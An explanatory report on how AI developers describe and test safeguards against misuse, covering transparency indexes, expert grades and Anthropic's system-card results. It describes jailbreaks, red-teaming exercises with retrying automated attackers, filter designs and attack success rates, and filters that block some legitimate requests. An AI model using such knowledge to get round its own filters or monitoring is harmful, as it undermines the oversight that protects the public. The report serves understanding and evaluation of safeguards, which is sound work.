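# What AI developers disclose about their safeguards against misuse, and how well those safeguards hold

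## Misuse, safeguards and the documents that describe them

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can serve as the base for many products, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant and a customer-service line. Its developer is the company that builds and releases it, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or the Chinese firm DeepSeek. A model that can help a chemistry student can also help a poisoner, so developers add safeguards against misuse and publish documents describing them. Some of these documents contain test results, while others contain little more than an assurance that the safeguards exist.

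### How people reach a model

Most people use a foundation model through a product such as a chat app. Programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. In both cases the model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then download this "open-weight" model and run or alter it without asking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis by more than 100 experts, sets out a finer scale of seven steps, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are free for any purpose.

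Safeguards depend mainly on who runs the model. A developer that hosts its own model can see requests, block them, close an account and repair a faulty filter for every user at once. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall weights after release, that the developer cannot make users install a fix, and that users can remove the safeguards far more easily than on a hosted model.

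### Misuse and accident

Unintentional harm arises in ordinary use, usually from false or biased answers. For example, a bank clerk might ask a model to draft a letter to customers about a new charge, and some customers might overdraw their accounts because the model got the amount wrong. In intentional misuse, the user wants the harmful result. A fraudster might ask the same model for a letter that passes for the bank's own and persuades customers to hand over their passwords, and would probably try again if the model refused.

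A tester can estimate how often a model will give the clerk a wrong amount by running a few thousand ordinary requests and counting the errors. This error rate is a fair guide to what clerks will meet, because they do not search for requests on which the model fails. The fraudster does, and may need only one that works, to use repeatedly or pass on to others. An average over ordinary requests does not measure how hard that request is to find. A safeguard that fails once in a thousand requests could therefore be excellent protection against accidents but hardly any obstacle to someone who spends an afternoon looking for a failure. Bengio and colleagues find a similar difference in the research, with monitoring and filters able to prevent many unintentional harms but less dependable against attacks tuned to defeat them.

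Developers tend to use the word "mitigation" for any measure that lowers a risk from a model, including measures to keep it from writing wrong amounts in letters. A misuse safeguard is a mitigation meant to stop people from using a model to do harm. When a developer lists misuse safeguards and other mitigations under one heading, a reader can easily mistake good results at preventing accidents for evidence that the safeguards stop fraudsters.

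A jailbreak is a method or input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, so an attacker who has one does not need to find another for each new task.

### The main kinds of safeguard

Refusal training changes the model itself. People or another AI model rate its answers, and the developer trains it to give the kind of answers that rate well. For a harmful request, that means declining. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, treats refusal training as the first line of defence but says it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. Developers try to strengthen it by attacking their own models and training on the attacks that succeed. Because this method relies on known attacks, it tends to lag behind people inventing new ones.

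A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for instance by removing certain material from the training data. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large developers, classifies this as "capability limitation" in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). A jailbreak cannot extract what the model never learned, but legitimate users lose the knowledge too. Bengio and colleagues also report that the approach seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

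Filters sit outside the model. An input filter checks the user's request, an output filter checks the answer, and either can block the exchange. Such filters are now standard on the most capable models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, though they can noticeably increase delay and computation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one current design. A small detector monitors Fable's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second, separately trained model checks only the flagged traffic, and its output is combined with the detector's to decide whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, an older, less capable model then answers blocked requests.

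Filters also block some legitimate requests. These blocks are called false refusals, and developers choose, within limits, how many to accept. Fable 5.1's filter allows users to search for security holes in source code but not in compiled programs. Anthropic regards searching compiled programs as more often an attacker's technique, and accepts that the filter will also block some people who have innocent reasons for doing it.

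Account checks and restricted access depend on who the user is. The developer may ask customers to identify themselves, or keep a more permissive version of the model for organisations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under both names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Among approved customers, this kind of scheme depends on the developer having judged them correctly.

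Once people are using a model, the developer uses software and staff to monitor for signs of misuse and bans the accounts responsible. OpenAI's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes the aim as catching malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm". This is a more modest aim than that of a filter, since it allows for some harmful answers getting out. Monitoring also fails against misuse that looks like ordinary work, and bans can shut out researchers who probe a model to make it safer.

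*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, groups such measures by function. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, limit what people who already have access can do. Access safeguards prevent dangerous people from getting access. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two types effective as new jailbreaks appear.

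Developers usually combine several safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that when one fails, another may still hold. This helps less when the safeguards fail on the same requests. If one jailbreak gets past both the refusal training and the filter, the filter adds no protection against it.

Filters and access rules sit outside the model, so the same model can be better guarded in one product than in another. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends that developers report separately on each major form in which they offer a model. It also finds that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and leave gaps on access controls and monitoring. A developer may therefore be relying heavily on measures for which outsiders have very little evidence.

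### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including harmful things, usually without its safeguards. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the safeguards prevent harmful use and how much they hinder legitimate users. Developers often report both in the same document, and readers can easily mistake one for the other.

In one capability evaluation, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working exploits, code that takes advantage of a security flaw. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. The result is good evidence of what the safeguards have to contain, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary Fable user could obtain such an exploit.

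Anthropic runs separate tests of coverage and robustness. Coverage is the share of a set of harmful examples that the filters flag. Robustness is how well the safeguards hold when a person or program is trying to get round them. Even a perfect coverage score doesn't show robustness, because nobody in that test is adapting to the filters.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes it from benchmark tests by its adversarial setting, and stresses the back-and-forth between human experts and the model. Testers often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the attacker gets help that the safeguards were meant to block. The two ways of counting can give very different figures for the same exercise.

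The version of a model that a developer tested also matters. Anthropic says which version it used for each evaluation, but it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable in one passage and "no safeguards" in another. The second description cannot be literally true, because Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests.

### Where developers write about safeguards

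A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with a model, but a prohibition alone does not stop anyone from misusing it. The AI Security Institute suggests rewriting such rules as requirements on the developer. A ban on using the model for cyber attacks, for example, becomes a claim that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so, and testers can then look for evidence against that claim. On enforcement, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) gives credit for explaining how the company identifies prohibited uses and what it then does, but not for a single line reserving the right to close accounts.

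A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks to test for and what safeguards each level of risk requires. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI also commits to identifying, for each safeguard, a way to measure its efficacy and a threshold it must meet. Safety frameworks set out commitments like these but do not include the measurements.

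Developers usually describe their safeguards against misuse in a system card, which some call a model card. They publish it with a new model, and it also reports the tests they ran. Anthropic also issues risk reports on a separate schedule. These cover all of its models and explain how the capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August with redactions. The two kinds of document rely on each other. For example, Anthropic's September system card rates the remaining risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible, and refers readers to the risk report for the reasons.

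In a threat report, a developer describes misuse it has found on its service and what it did in response, such as banning accounts. These reports are among the few public sources on what real attackers do with hosted models. They can only cover misuse the developer noticed, so a short report could mean there was little misuse or that monitoring missed most of it.

### Four levels of disclosure

A developer can disclose a safeguard at four levels:

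1. The developer describes the safeguard.
2. The developer matches the safeguard to a stated risk.
3. The developer measures the safeguard's effect and reports the result.
4. Outsiders can repeat or check the measurement.

The scheme adapts four indicators that *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses to score developers. The last of those indicators requires published code and prompts, but level four also accepts a check by an independent body with private access. The levels grade how much a developer discloses about a safeguard, not how well it works, so a poor filter can rank high if its developer documents it thoroughly.

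Suppose a developer has a filter to block the fraudster's letters. At level one, the system card might say, "We use classifiers to detect and block fraudulent content." Readers learn that a filter exists, but not what it classifies as fraud or which products use it.

At level two, the developer explains that the filter checks answers for letters impersonating a bank, and that it is meant to prevent mass fraud by people with little technical skill. The developer also says that the filter runs in the chat app and the API but not in a special version for banks' own security teams. A reader can now look for gaps, such as whether the filter covers letters from a fake tax office, but still has no evidence that the filter works.

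At level three, the developer reports that the filter blocked 1,940 of 2,000 fraudulent requests written by its staff, or 97%. This measurement may be accurate, but the staff did not try again after a block. Suppose the developer also hired ten red-teamers, gave each 20 hours and an ordinary customer account, and found that they obtained a usable letter for 31 of 50 set tasks. The attack success rate by task for the same filter would then be 62%. A fuller report would give both figures, the testers' access and effort, and the rate of false refusals, for example 80 blocks in 10,000 genuine bank letters, or 0.8%.

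It would also give the result with the filter switched off. If refusal training alone stops 96% of the staff's requests, the filter accounts for very little of the 97%. Bommasani and colleagues note that anyone reproducing an evaluation of a mitigation will usually need details of a comparison like this, for example with a version of the model without it.

At level four, the developer might publish its test requests and scoring rules, or describe them well enough for others to build a reasonable equivalent. A public list of the requests that got through would help fraudsters, so the developer could instead give an independent laboratory access to the model with the filter on and off, and let it publish its own figures. This check is more useful if the laboratory chooses its own tasks and can publish a bad result without the developer's approval. It also needs a date and a version number,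 because jailbreaks spread and developers revise their filters. For the same reason, the AI Security Institute asks developers to plan for regular reassessment even when a safeguard looks strong enough at release.

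## Counts and gradings of what companies publish

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities write a list of questions and count how many each company's publications answer. They have done this three times, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. In the latest round, eight of 13 companies listed their mitigations, but only three reported whether the mitigations had any effect.

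### How the index works

The index has 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. A company gets a point for each yes, so scores run from 0 to 100. Companies earn points for disclosing information, regardless of its content.

The researchers judge each company by one flagship model. They and the companies chose the models for the 2025 edition in May of that year, so the results cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Meta's Llama 4 and others from around that time. The index does not cover models released in 2026, because the December 2025 edition is still the latest.

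The team has changed how it gathers information twice. In 2023 it searched for public documents. In 2024 it asked companies to write reports covering all 100 indicators, and many of them disclosed information they had never published before. For 2025 the team contacted 23 companies. Seven sent in reports, and the team wrote reports on six others that it thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI. An AI agent helped it search for information on those six. Bommasani and colleagues report that 30% of companies agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they have no score.

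Two members of the team then score every indicator independently. In 2025 they judged 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and disagreed on 138, which they settled by discussion. Each company next receives its draft scores and can contest them. According to Wan and colleagues, companies corrected or expanded about 19 answers each in 2025, which raised the average score by almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli firm that sells models to businesses, gained 19 points.

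Ten points is more than the gap between any two of Google (41), Amazon (39) and OpenAI (35). The 2025 paper also gives two totals each for Anthropic (46 and 43) and Meta (31 and 28). The ranking in the middle of the table therefore deserves little attention. The answers to individual questions are more useful, though only a few of the 100 questions concern misuse.

### Intentional harm in the first two editions

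The 2023 indicators treated unintentional harm, such as bias, separately from intentional harm, such as disinformation. For each, Bommasani and colleagues looked for evaluations that the developer had carried out and published by the time of release. They reported that, of the ten developers they scored, "none evaluate multiple intentional harms their models could facilitate". A developer that had published a test for only one kind of misuse would not have earned the point. Even so, publishing tests for more than one was a modest requirement for companies whose models could already write phishing letters and propaganda.

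Five further indicators covered mitigations. A developer could earn one point each for describing, demonstrating and evaluating its mitigations, one if outsiders could reproduce the evaluation, and one if they could carry out their own. No developer earned either of the last two. Developers averaged 26% on these five indicators, compared with 62% on the indicators for what models can do. Meta and OpenAI scored highest, with three points each, while AI21 Labs, Stability AI and Hugging Face scored none.

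The 2024 edition kept the same 100 indicators and covered 14 developers. The average total rose from 37 to 58. The average for risks was 47%, up from 24% the year before, but the average for mitigations was only 31%. Part of the overall rise came from the new procedure, which let companies include new information in their reports. On average, each did so for about 17 indicators. They seem to have had much less to add about whether their safeguards worked, or to have been less willing to add it.

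### From listing a mitigation to measuring it

In 2025 the team rewrote the mitigation indicators as a sequence in which each is more demanding than the last. The four levels of disclosure set out earlier come from this sequence. Of the 13 companies, eight listed the mitigations they had applied, five matched them to particular risks, three reported their effect, and none published enough for outsiders to repeat the measurement.

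The published scores also include a fifth indicator, on how the company protects the model's weights from theft. Wan and colleagues name the companies that met the first three indicators, and the theft column in the full results below is deduced from the totals.

| Company | Lists mitigations | Matches them to risks | Reports their effect | Allows reproduction | Describes protection against theft | Score |
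|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 80% |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 80% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 80% |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 60% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 60% |
| Google | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 40% |
| Writer | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 40% |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | No | No | No | 20% |
| Mistral | No | No | No | No | Yes | 20% |
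| Alibaba | No | No | No | No | No | 0% |
| Meta | No | No | No | No | No | 0% |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | No | No | 0% |
| xAI | No | No | No | No | No | 0% |

The average score is 37%, but it falls to 31% without the column on protection against theft of model weights. Mistral, the French developer, earned its entire score in that column. Such protection is important because a thief could remove the safeguards from the weights, but it has little to do with whether a filter stops a fraudster with an ordinary account.

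For their flagship models of early 2025, Google, Writer and DeepSeek described their mitigations but not which risk each one addressed, so an outsider who wanted to test a mitigation would first have to guess what it was meant to prevent. AI21 Labs and Amazon matched mitigations to risks but published no results. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of whether their mitigations had any effect.

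Even this group may not have measured resistance to misuse. The indicator reads: "Does the developer evaluate and disclose the impact of post-training mitigations?" A developer can satisfy it with a test on a fixed list of harmful requests, because the indicator does not require testers to try again after a refusal. It also does not specify whether the mitigation must be aimed at misuse or at accidents.

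The result for reproduction also needs careful interpretation. Earlier editions had no clear standard for what made an evaluation reproducible, so for 2025 the team required developers to publish the code and prompts. A developer that kept its successful attack prompts private but let a trusted laboratory check the result would get no point. The 2023 edition had a separate indicator for third-party tests of mitigations, which might have credited such a check, but the 2025 edition has no equivalent. It does record that five companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, but the question does not cover whether those parties tested the safeguards or only the model's capabilities.

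Companies were much more forthcoming about defences in their products. Another group of indicators, called downstream mitigations, includes whether a company discloses measures against adversarial attacks in its own products and whether it offers such measures to businesses that build on its model. The average for this group was 75%, and seven companies got full marks. Every company also published rules on permitted and prohibited uses. A company can earn all of these points by describing what it has, which is the easiest kind of disclosure. Scores are lower on indicators that cover results.

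Disclosure was also patchy on what happens after release. Seven indicators cover, for example, whether a company reports misuse incidents, pays people who find flaws, and promises not to sue researchers who probe its model in good faith. IBM met all seven, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. OpenAI did better on payments for flaws than Anthropic, which ran a programme but did not publish key terms.

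### Why the averages do not form a trend

The average mitigation score was 26% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 37% in 2025. These figures are not good evidence of slow but steady progress, because the set of companies was different each year and most of the indicators changed in 2025. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in the 2025 edition. The team wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones by changing, splitting or merging them. The 2025 mitigation score also includes the question about theft, which the earlier scores did not.

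The most serious change for misuse is that the 2025 edition combines intentional harm, unintentional harm, and the model's general limitations and trustworthiness into a single group of questions about risk. Four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) earned the point for evaluating risks before release and publishing the results. Readers cannot tell from that point whether a company tested for intentional harm, ordinary errors, or both. The 2023 finding that no developer had evaluated several intentional harms may well be out of date, but readers can no longer use the index to check it.

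After the merger, the index still covers misuse through its questions about incidents and adversarial attacks, but it loses the distinction where it mattered most. One argument for the change is that developers divide up risks in different ways. The new indicators let each company list its own risks, and its tests are then judged against that list. The drawback is that a narrow list makes the later questions easier to answer.

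The totals are hardly more comparable. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The fall must partly reflect stricter questions and the addition of companies with low scores. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and try to allow for it by looking only at the nine companies they scored in both years, seven of which went down. This removes the effect of the new companies but not of the stricter questions, and two of the nine had also stopped writing their own reports.

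Better evidence of a decline comes from comparing a company's disclosures on the same subject in successive years. In 2024, OpenAI's answer on how it enforced its usage policy described human reviewers and automated detection, with warnings, suspensions and bans for repeat offenders. The corresponding passage for o3 in 2025 said little more than that the model could refuse to generate an image if a request might break the rules. Meta had listed the categories of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. Both companies disclosed less than before, but this is not evidence that OpenAI had stopped banning people. With a billion users, it would have had strong reasons to continue.

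### What else a point can measure

A score also depends on how much work a company puts into the exercise. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose reports the team had to write. They also did better on the mitigation indicators. All of the seven except Meta had listed their mitigations, compared with only Anthropic and DeepSeek among the other six.

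Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for why companies that wrote their own reports scored higher, and both are probably right. These companies can include facts that nobody outside could have found, and companies that refuse to take part may be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tested the second explanation on six indicators that depend on things a company must already have made public, such as downloadable weights or a log of changes. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others 3.5, a much smaller gap than in the full scores. This suggests that a good deal of the difference in the full scores comes from the reporting itself.

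Companies can also learn to write for the scorers. For 2025 the team supplied an example of a satisfactory answer to each question. IBM followed the format of these examples almost everywhere and scored 95, the highest total in the index's history. This was not improper, since the examples were meant to get clearer answers, and they did. But a 50-point gap between two companies may be partly due to only one of them having a diligent employee to write its answers.

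Developers of open models raised a different objection soon after the first edition. Nathan Lambert and others argued in 2023 that the index distorted the idea of transparency, because many of its questions suited companies selling a product and counted against research projects that had documented their work in the open. One example is BLOOMZ, a model from the open research collaboration BigScience. It received full marks for basic information about the model and for access to it, and 86% for information about the labour behind its data, but it scored zero for risks and mitigations. Its total was just below Meta's.

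The objection has some merit for the total score, which combines answers on such different subjects that a high number is hard to interpret. It has less merit for mitigations, because a research project that releases a model with no safeguards, and says nothing about them, has told its users nothing about protection against misuse, however much it has disclosed about its data. Later editions partly addressed the criticism. The 2025 team excluded non-profit and academic developers because, it said, their practices naturally differ from those of companies, and it thanked Lambert as one of three outside experts who reviewed the new indicators.

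There is also a possible conflict of interest. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the lead researchers took a job at Google in October 2025. The team disclosed these ties and says that the scores were final before the move and that the partnerships did not affect them. It also publishes the report behind each company's score, so readers can check whether IBM's answers justify its score.

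### Silence and safety

Counts of disclosures are a poor measure of how safe a model is, and can overstate or understate it. A company may have a good safeguard without disclosing it. The best example is the protection of model weights, one of the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies began making to the White House in 2023. A 2025 study by Wang and others, which Wan and colleagues cite, looked for public evidence that the companies were keeping their commitments and found the least for this one. Of the 16 companies that had signed, 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

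A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index had disclosed their security measures. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the index, because some companies disclosed the information in response to it. The two groups of companies overlap only in part, so the figures do not measure a change directly. Several large companies had probably been guarding their most valuable property before the university team contacted them, but had seen no reason to say so.

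Companies often cite security as a reason for not disclosing information. This argument has some merit for misuse safeguards, because a detailed account of a filter could help people get round it, but the indicators rarely require that much detail. Google and Anthropic both cited security or confidentiality when declining to answer other questions, yet they described how they protect their model weights. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that a company can meet the standard with little or no harm to security. Companies also give other reasons for not disclosing information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's stated reason was that the information was proprietary and that it wanted to protect its competitive position.

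When a company does not disclose its safeguards, outsiders cannot tell whether it has an excellent private filter or none at all, and a company with none has reason to avoid scrutiny. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may also be reluctant to publish results on risks because these could become evidence in a lawsuit, whereas good results on capabilities attract customers. If so, the companies with the worst results would be the least likely to publish them, and the three that reported on their mitigations in 2025 may give too favourable a picture of the industry.

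A company can also disclose a great deal about a model that is easy to misuse. IBM, the most transparent company in the index, scored 100% on the indicators for risk and was the only company to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. Its report gave seven scores from a test called ATTAQ, ranging from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. The scores are labelled Granite 3.0, although the flagship being assessed was Granite 3.3. They help people compare models on the same test, but they do not measure how long a determined person would need to get a harmful answer. Granite is also an open-weight model, so IBM is among the companies with the least control over how people use their models.

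### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, uses expert judgement instead of counts to assess nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, and sent companies a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Seven outside specialists in AI and its governance then read the evidence and gave letter grades from A+ down to F.

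The areas closest to misuse safeguards are risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D |
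| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

These grades reflect quality, which the transparency index does not measure. The panel can mark a company down for a vague threshold or a weak test even if the company has published it in full. It can also consider events, which a count of publications does not cover. For example, it failed xAI on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children on a large scale.

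Nobody can trace how the institute's reviewers arrived at a grade, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, not every reviewer graded every area, and the individual grades are confidential. The transparency index reports how often its two scorers agreed, but the institute gives no such figure. Small differences in grades are again unreliable. For example, OpenAI's average of 2.28 appears as a C in the institute's table and as a C+ in its text.

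None of the grades measures misuse safeguards alone. Three of the six indicators for risk assessment concern capability evaluations: whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, how hard it tries to bring them out, and whether it runs trials to measure how much the model helps people cause harm. The leading companies' evaluations include tests of model versions trained to be helpful without refusing. The other three indicators cover independent review of the company's evaluations, external testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. A company could do well on all six without publishing an attack success rate.

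The area called current harms comes closer to grading how well safeguards hold. The institute says it covers performance on safety benchmarks and the robustness of safeguards against adversarial attack. Four of its nine indicators are sets of benchmark results, and another covers whether a company prevents customers from training the safeguards out of a hosted model. The rest include watermarks, privacy, safety incidents and military work. Anthropic's B- thus combines good benchmark results with criticism of its work for the Pentagon, and is not a grade for how well its filters hold. One reviewer considered passing the benchmarks only "basic functionality", and the institute advises readers to treat them as a minimum.

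The panel's written comments are more informative than its grades. The reviewers found that no company had run a trial with human participants to measure how much its flagship model would help someone cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its own safety evaluations. The reviewers often doubted the independence of outside testers, in some cases because Google DeepMind or OpenAI had paid the testers. The institute had added survey questions about financial ties and commercial dependence between companies and their testers.

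Five of the nine companies had published a safety framework, but the thresholds in these frameworks were rarely quantitative, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a company should have strengthened its safeguards. Reviewers also objected that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors do not apply similar ones. In a comment on the Future of Life Institute's website, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sat on the panel, accuses companies of retreating from promises to release new systems only with safety measures that match the systems' capabilities.

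The institute's own strong views affect the scores. Its indicators for information sharing include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer with first-rate misuse safeguards could reasonably decline to do either. This matters less for the three areas in the table, but the overall grade is an average of all six areas.

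The two indexes broadly agree. Anthropic and OpenAI are near the top for mitigations in one and lead the other, while xAI and Mistral do badly in both. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both teams worked largely from the same company documents. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, cannot verify individual claims, and has to assume official reports are truthful.

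## What developers report about models they host

Both indexes relied mainly on documents that the companies had written about themselves. For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the most important of these is the system card. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them, hires the outside testers and decides what counts as a failure. The figures may well be accurate, but readers cannot check many of them.

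Anthropic had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and tied for the top mitigations score in the transparency index, so its documents should be among the industry's best. Its September 2026 card is over 200 pages long and covers its previous release, which consists of the public Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1.

### One card, by type of misuse

The table shows the card's main results on misuse. "API" means the model as programmers receive it, without added instructions. "App" means Anthropic's chat app, which gives the model a system prompt (standing instructions that include safety rules). The API and app percentages show the share of responses that were harmless, or of conversations that the model handled appropriately, measured without the filters.

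| Type of misuse | Plain harmful requests | Persistent attempts | Who made the attempts | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Top score for the filters | No working exploit from Fable alone; useful answers to 2 of 200 chat queries | Three outside firms and an automated attacker | Fewer than Fable 5, more than Opus 5 |
| Biological weapons | No section on the filters | Worse than Mythos 5 (API) | AI-simulated users | No section on the filters |
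| Child sexual abuse | API 99.90%, app 99.98% | API 84%, app 100% | AI-simulated users | API 0%, app 0.17% |
| Fraud | No section of its own | No section of its own | No section of its own | No section of its own |
| All 16 policy areas | API 94.67%, app 99.53% | Reported by area, not as a total | AI-simulated users | API 0%, app 0.34% |

Cyberattacks are the only type of misuse for which the card has separate sections on how much the safeguards catch and how well they hold under attack.

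### Cyberattacks

To train the cyber filters, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks produced by its automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks where the model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible. A filter trained this way should do well on a fixed set of harmful examples, and this one got the top score.

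The filters also triggered consistently in all the capability tests, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5.1. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives its users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. This is reasonable for people who ask openly, but for people who try to evade the filters, it depends on the robustness tests.

In the internal robustness test, a model without safeguards acts as the attacker. It can call Fable up to 400 times, is told when a filter blocks it, and can retry. Each task has a concrete goal in a sealed environment, such as running ransomware, and software checks whether the attacker achieved it. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic had changed some of the tasks since its previous report, so it retested the older models, with eight runs per model. The new scores are therefore comparable with each other, but not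 with those in earlier cards.

Trajectory Labs, a contractor, attacked Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, sending more than 6,500 requests to try to reproduce exploits for publicly known security flaws. Its testers found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone, but they reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that in all 11, Fable had given only help that its policy allows. Seven produced no exploit. In the other four, the testers got an exploit after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

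Those four cases are hard to classify. Anthropic has a point that Fable did not supply the dangerous part, but a working exploit is just as useful to an attacker if two models helped write it. Anthropic also expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable's help, but it did not measure this. Running the same tasks with only the weaker model would have shown how much Fable contributed.

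Anthropic does not give the total number of tasks alongside these results, so readers also can't calculate an attack success rate by task. Four tasks, for example, would be 80% of a set of five but 8% of a set of 50.

Another contractor, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Anthropic does not say how many hours this took. The security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 24 scenarios involving vulnerable code and obtained no working exploits. It also tried to extract information on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries, which could serve attack or defence, and succeeded on only two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones.

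Together these tests are decent evidence that Fable 5.1's cyber filters are hard to beat. Anthropic describes jailbreaking them as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". However, the only figure for human effort is 74 hours, which a criminal group of ten could put in over one working day.

### Everyday abuse

Anthropic tests other kinds of harmful request with prompts in seven languages across 16 areas of its usage policy. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. In the app, where Anthropic adds its own instructions, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.53%. Those instructions cut the rate of harmful responses by a factor of about 11, from 5.3% to 0.5%. They also slightly increased refusals of benign requests on sensitive subjects, from none through the API to 0.34% in the app.

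The lower API figure probably overstates the danger. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, came from questions about illegal drugs. The model often refused the explicit request but then gave practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic's graders were deliberately strict, and they failed many answers that discouraged drug use.

Anthropic also tests how the model behaves over longer conversations. Its policy experts describe a user with a harmful aim, and another Claude model plays that user. In the child safety tests, Fable 5.1 through the API gave a harmless response to 99.90% of single requests but behaved appropriately in only 84% of conversations, with a margin of error of six points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a conversation has many turns and one bad answer is enough to fail it. Even so, judging the model by single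 requests alone would give far too favourable an idea of how it responds to a persistent user.

The model reliably refused clearly adversarial requests about child sexual abuse. Its failures included overly specific information about how abusers operate. Anthropic argues that the same detail is available in publications on protecting children, so it would not help an abuser much. In the app, the model handled every conversation appropriately. Anthropic encourages businesses that use the API to write safety instructions similar to the app's, so how well their products resist this kind of misuse depends partly on whether they do.

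In September, Anthropic also introduced a test on influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens on social media. It has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and graders count even partial help as harmful. This is stricter than failing the model only when it completes the whole task.

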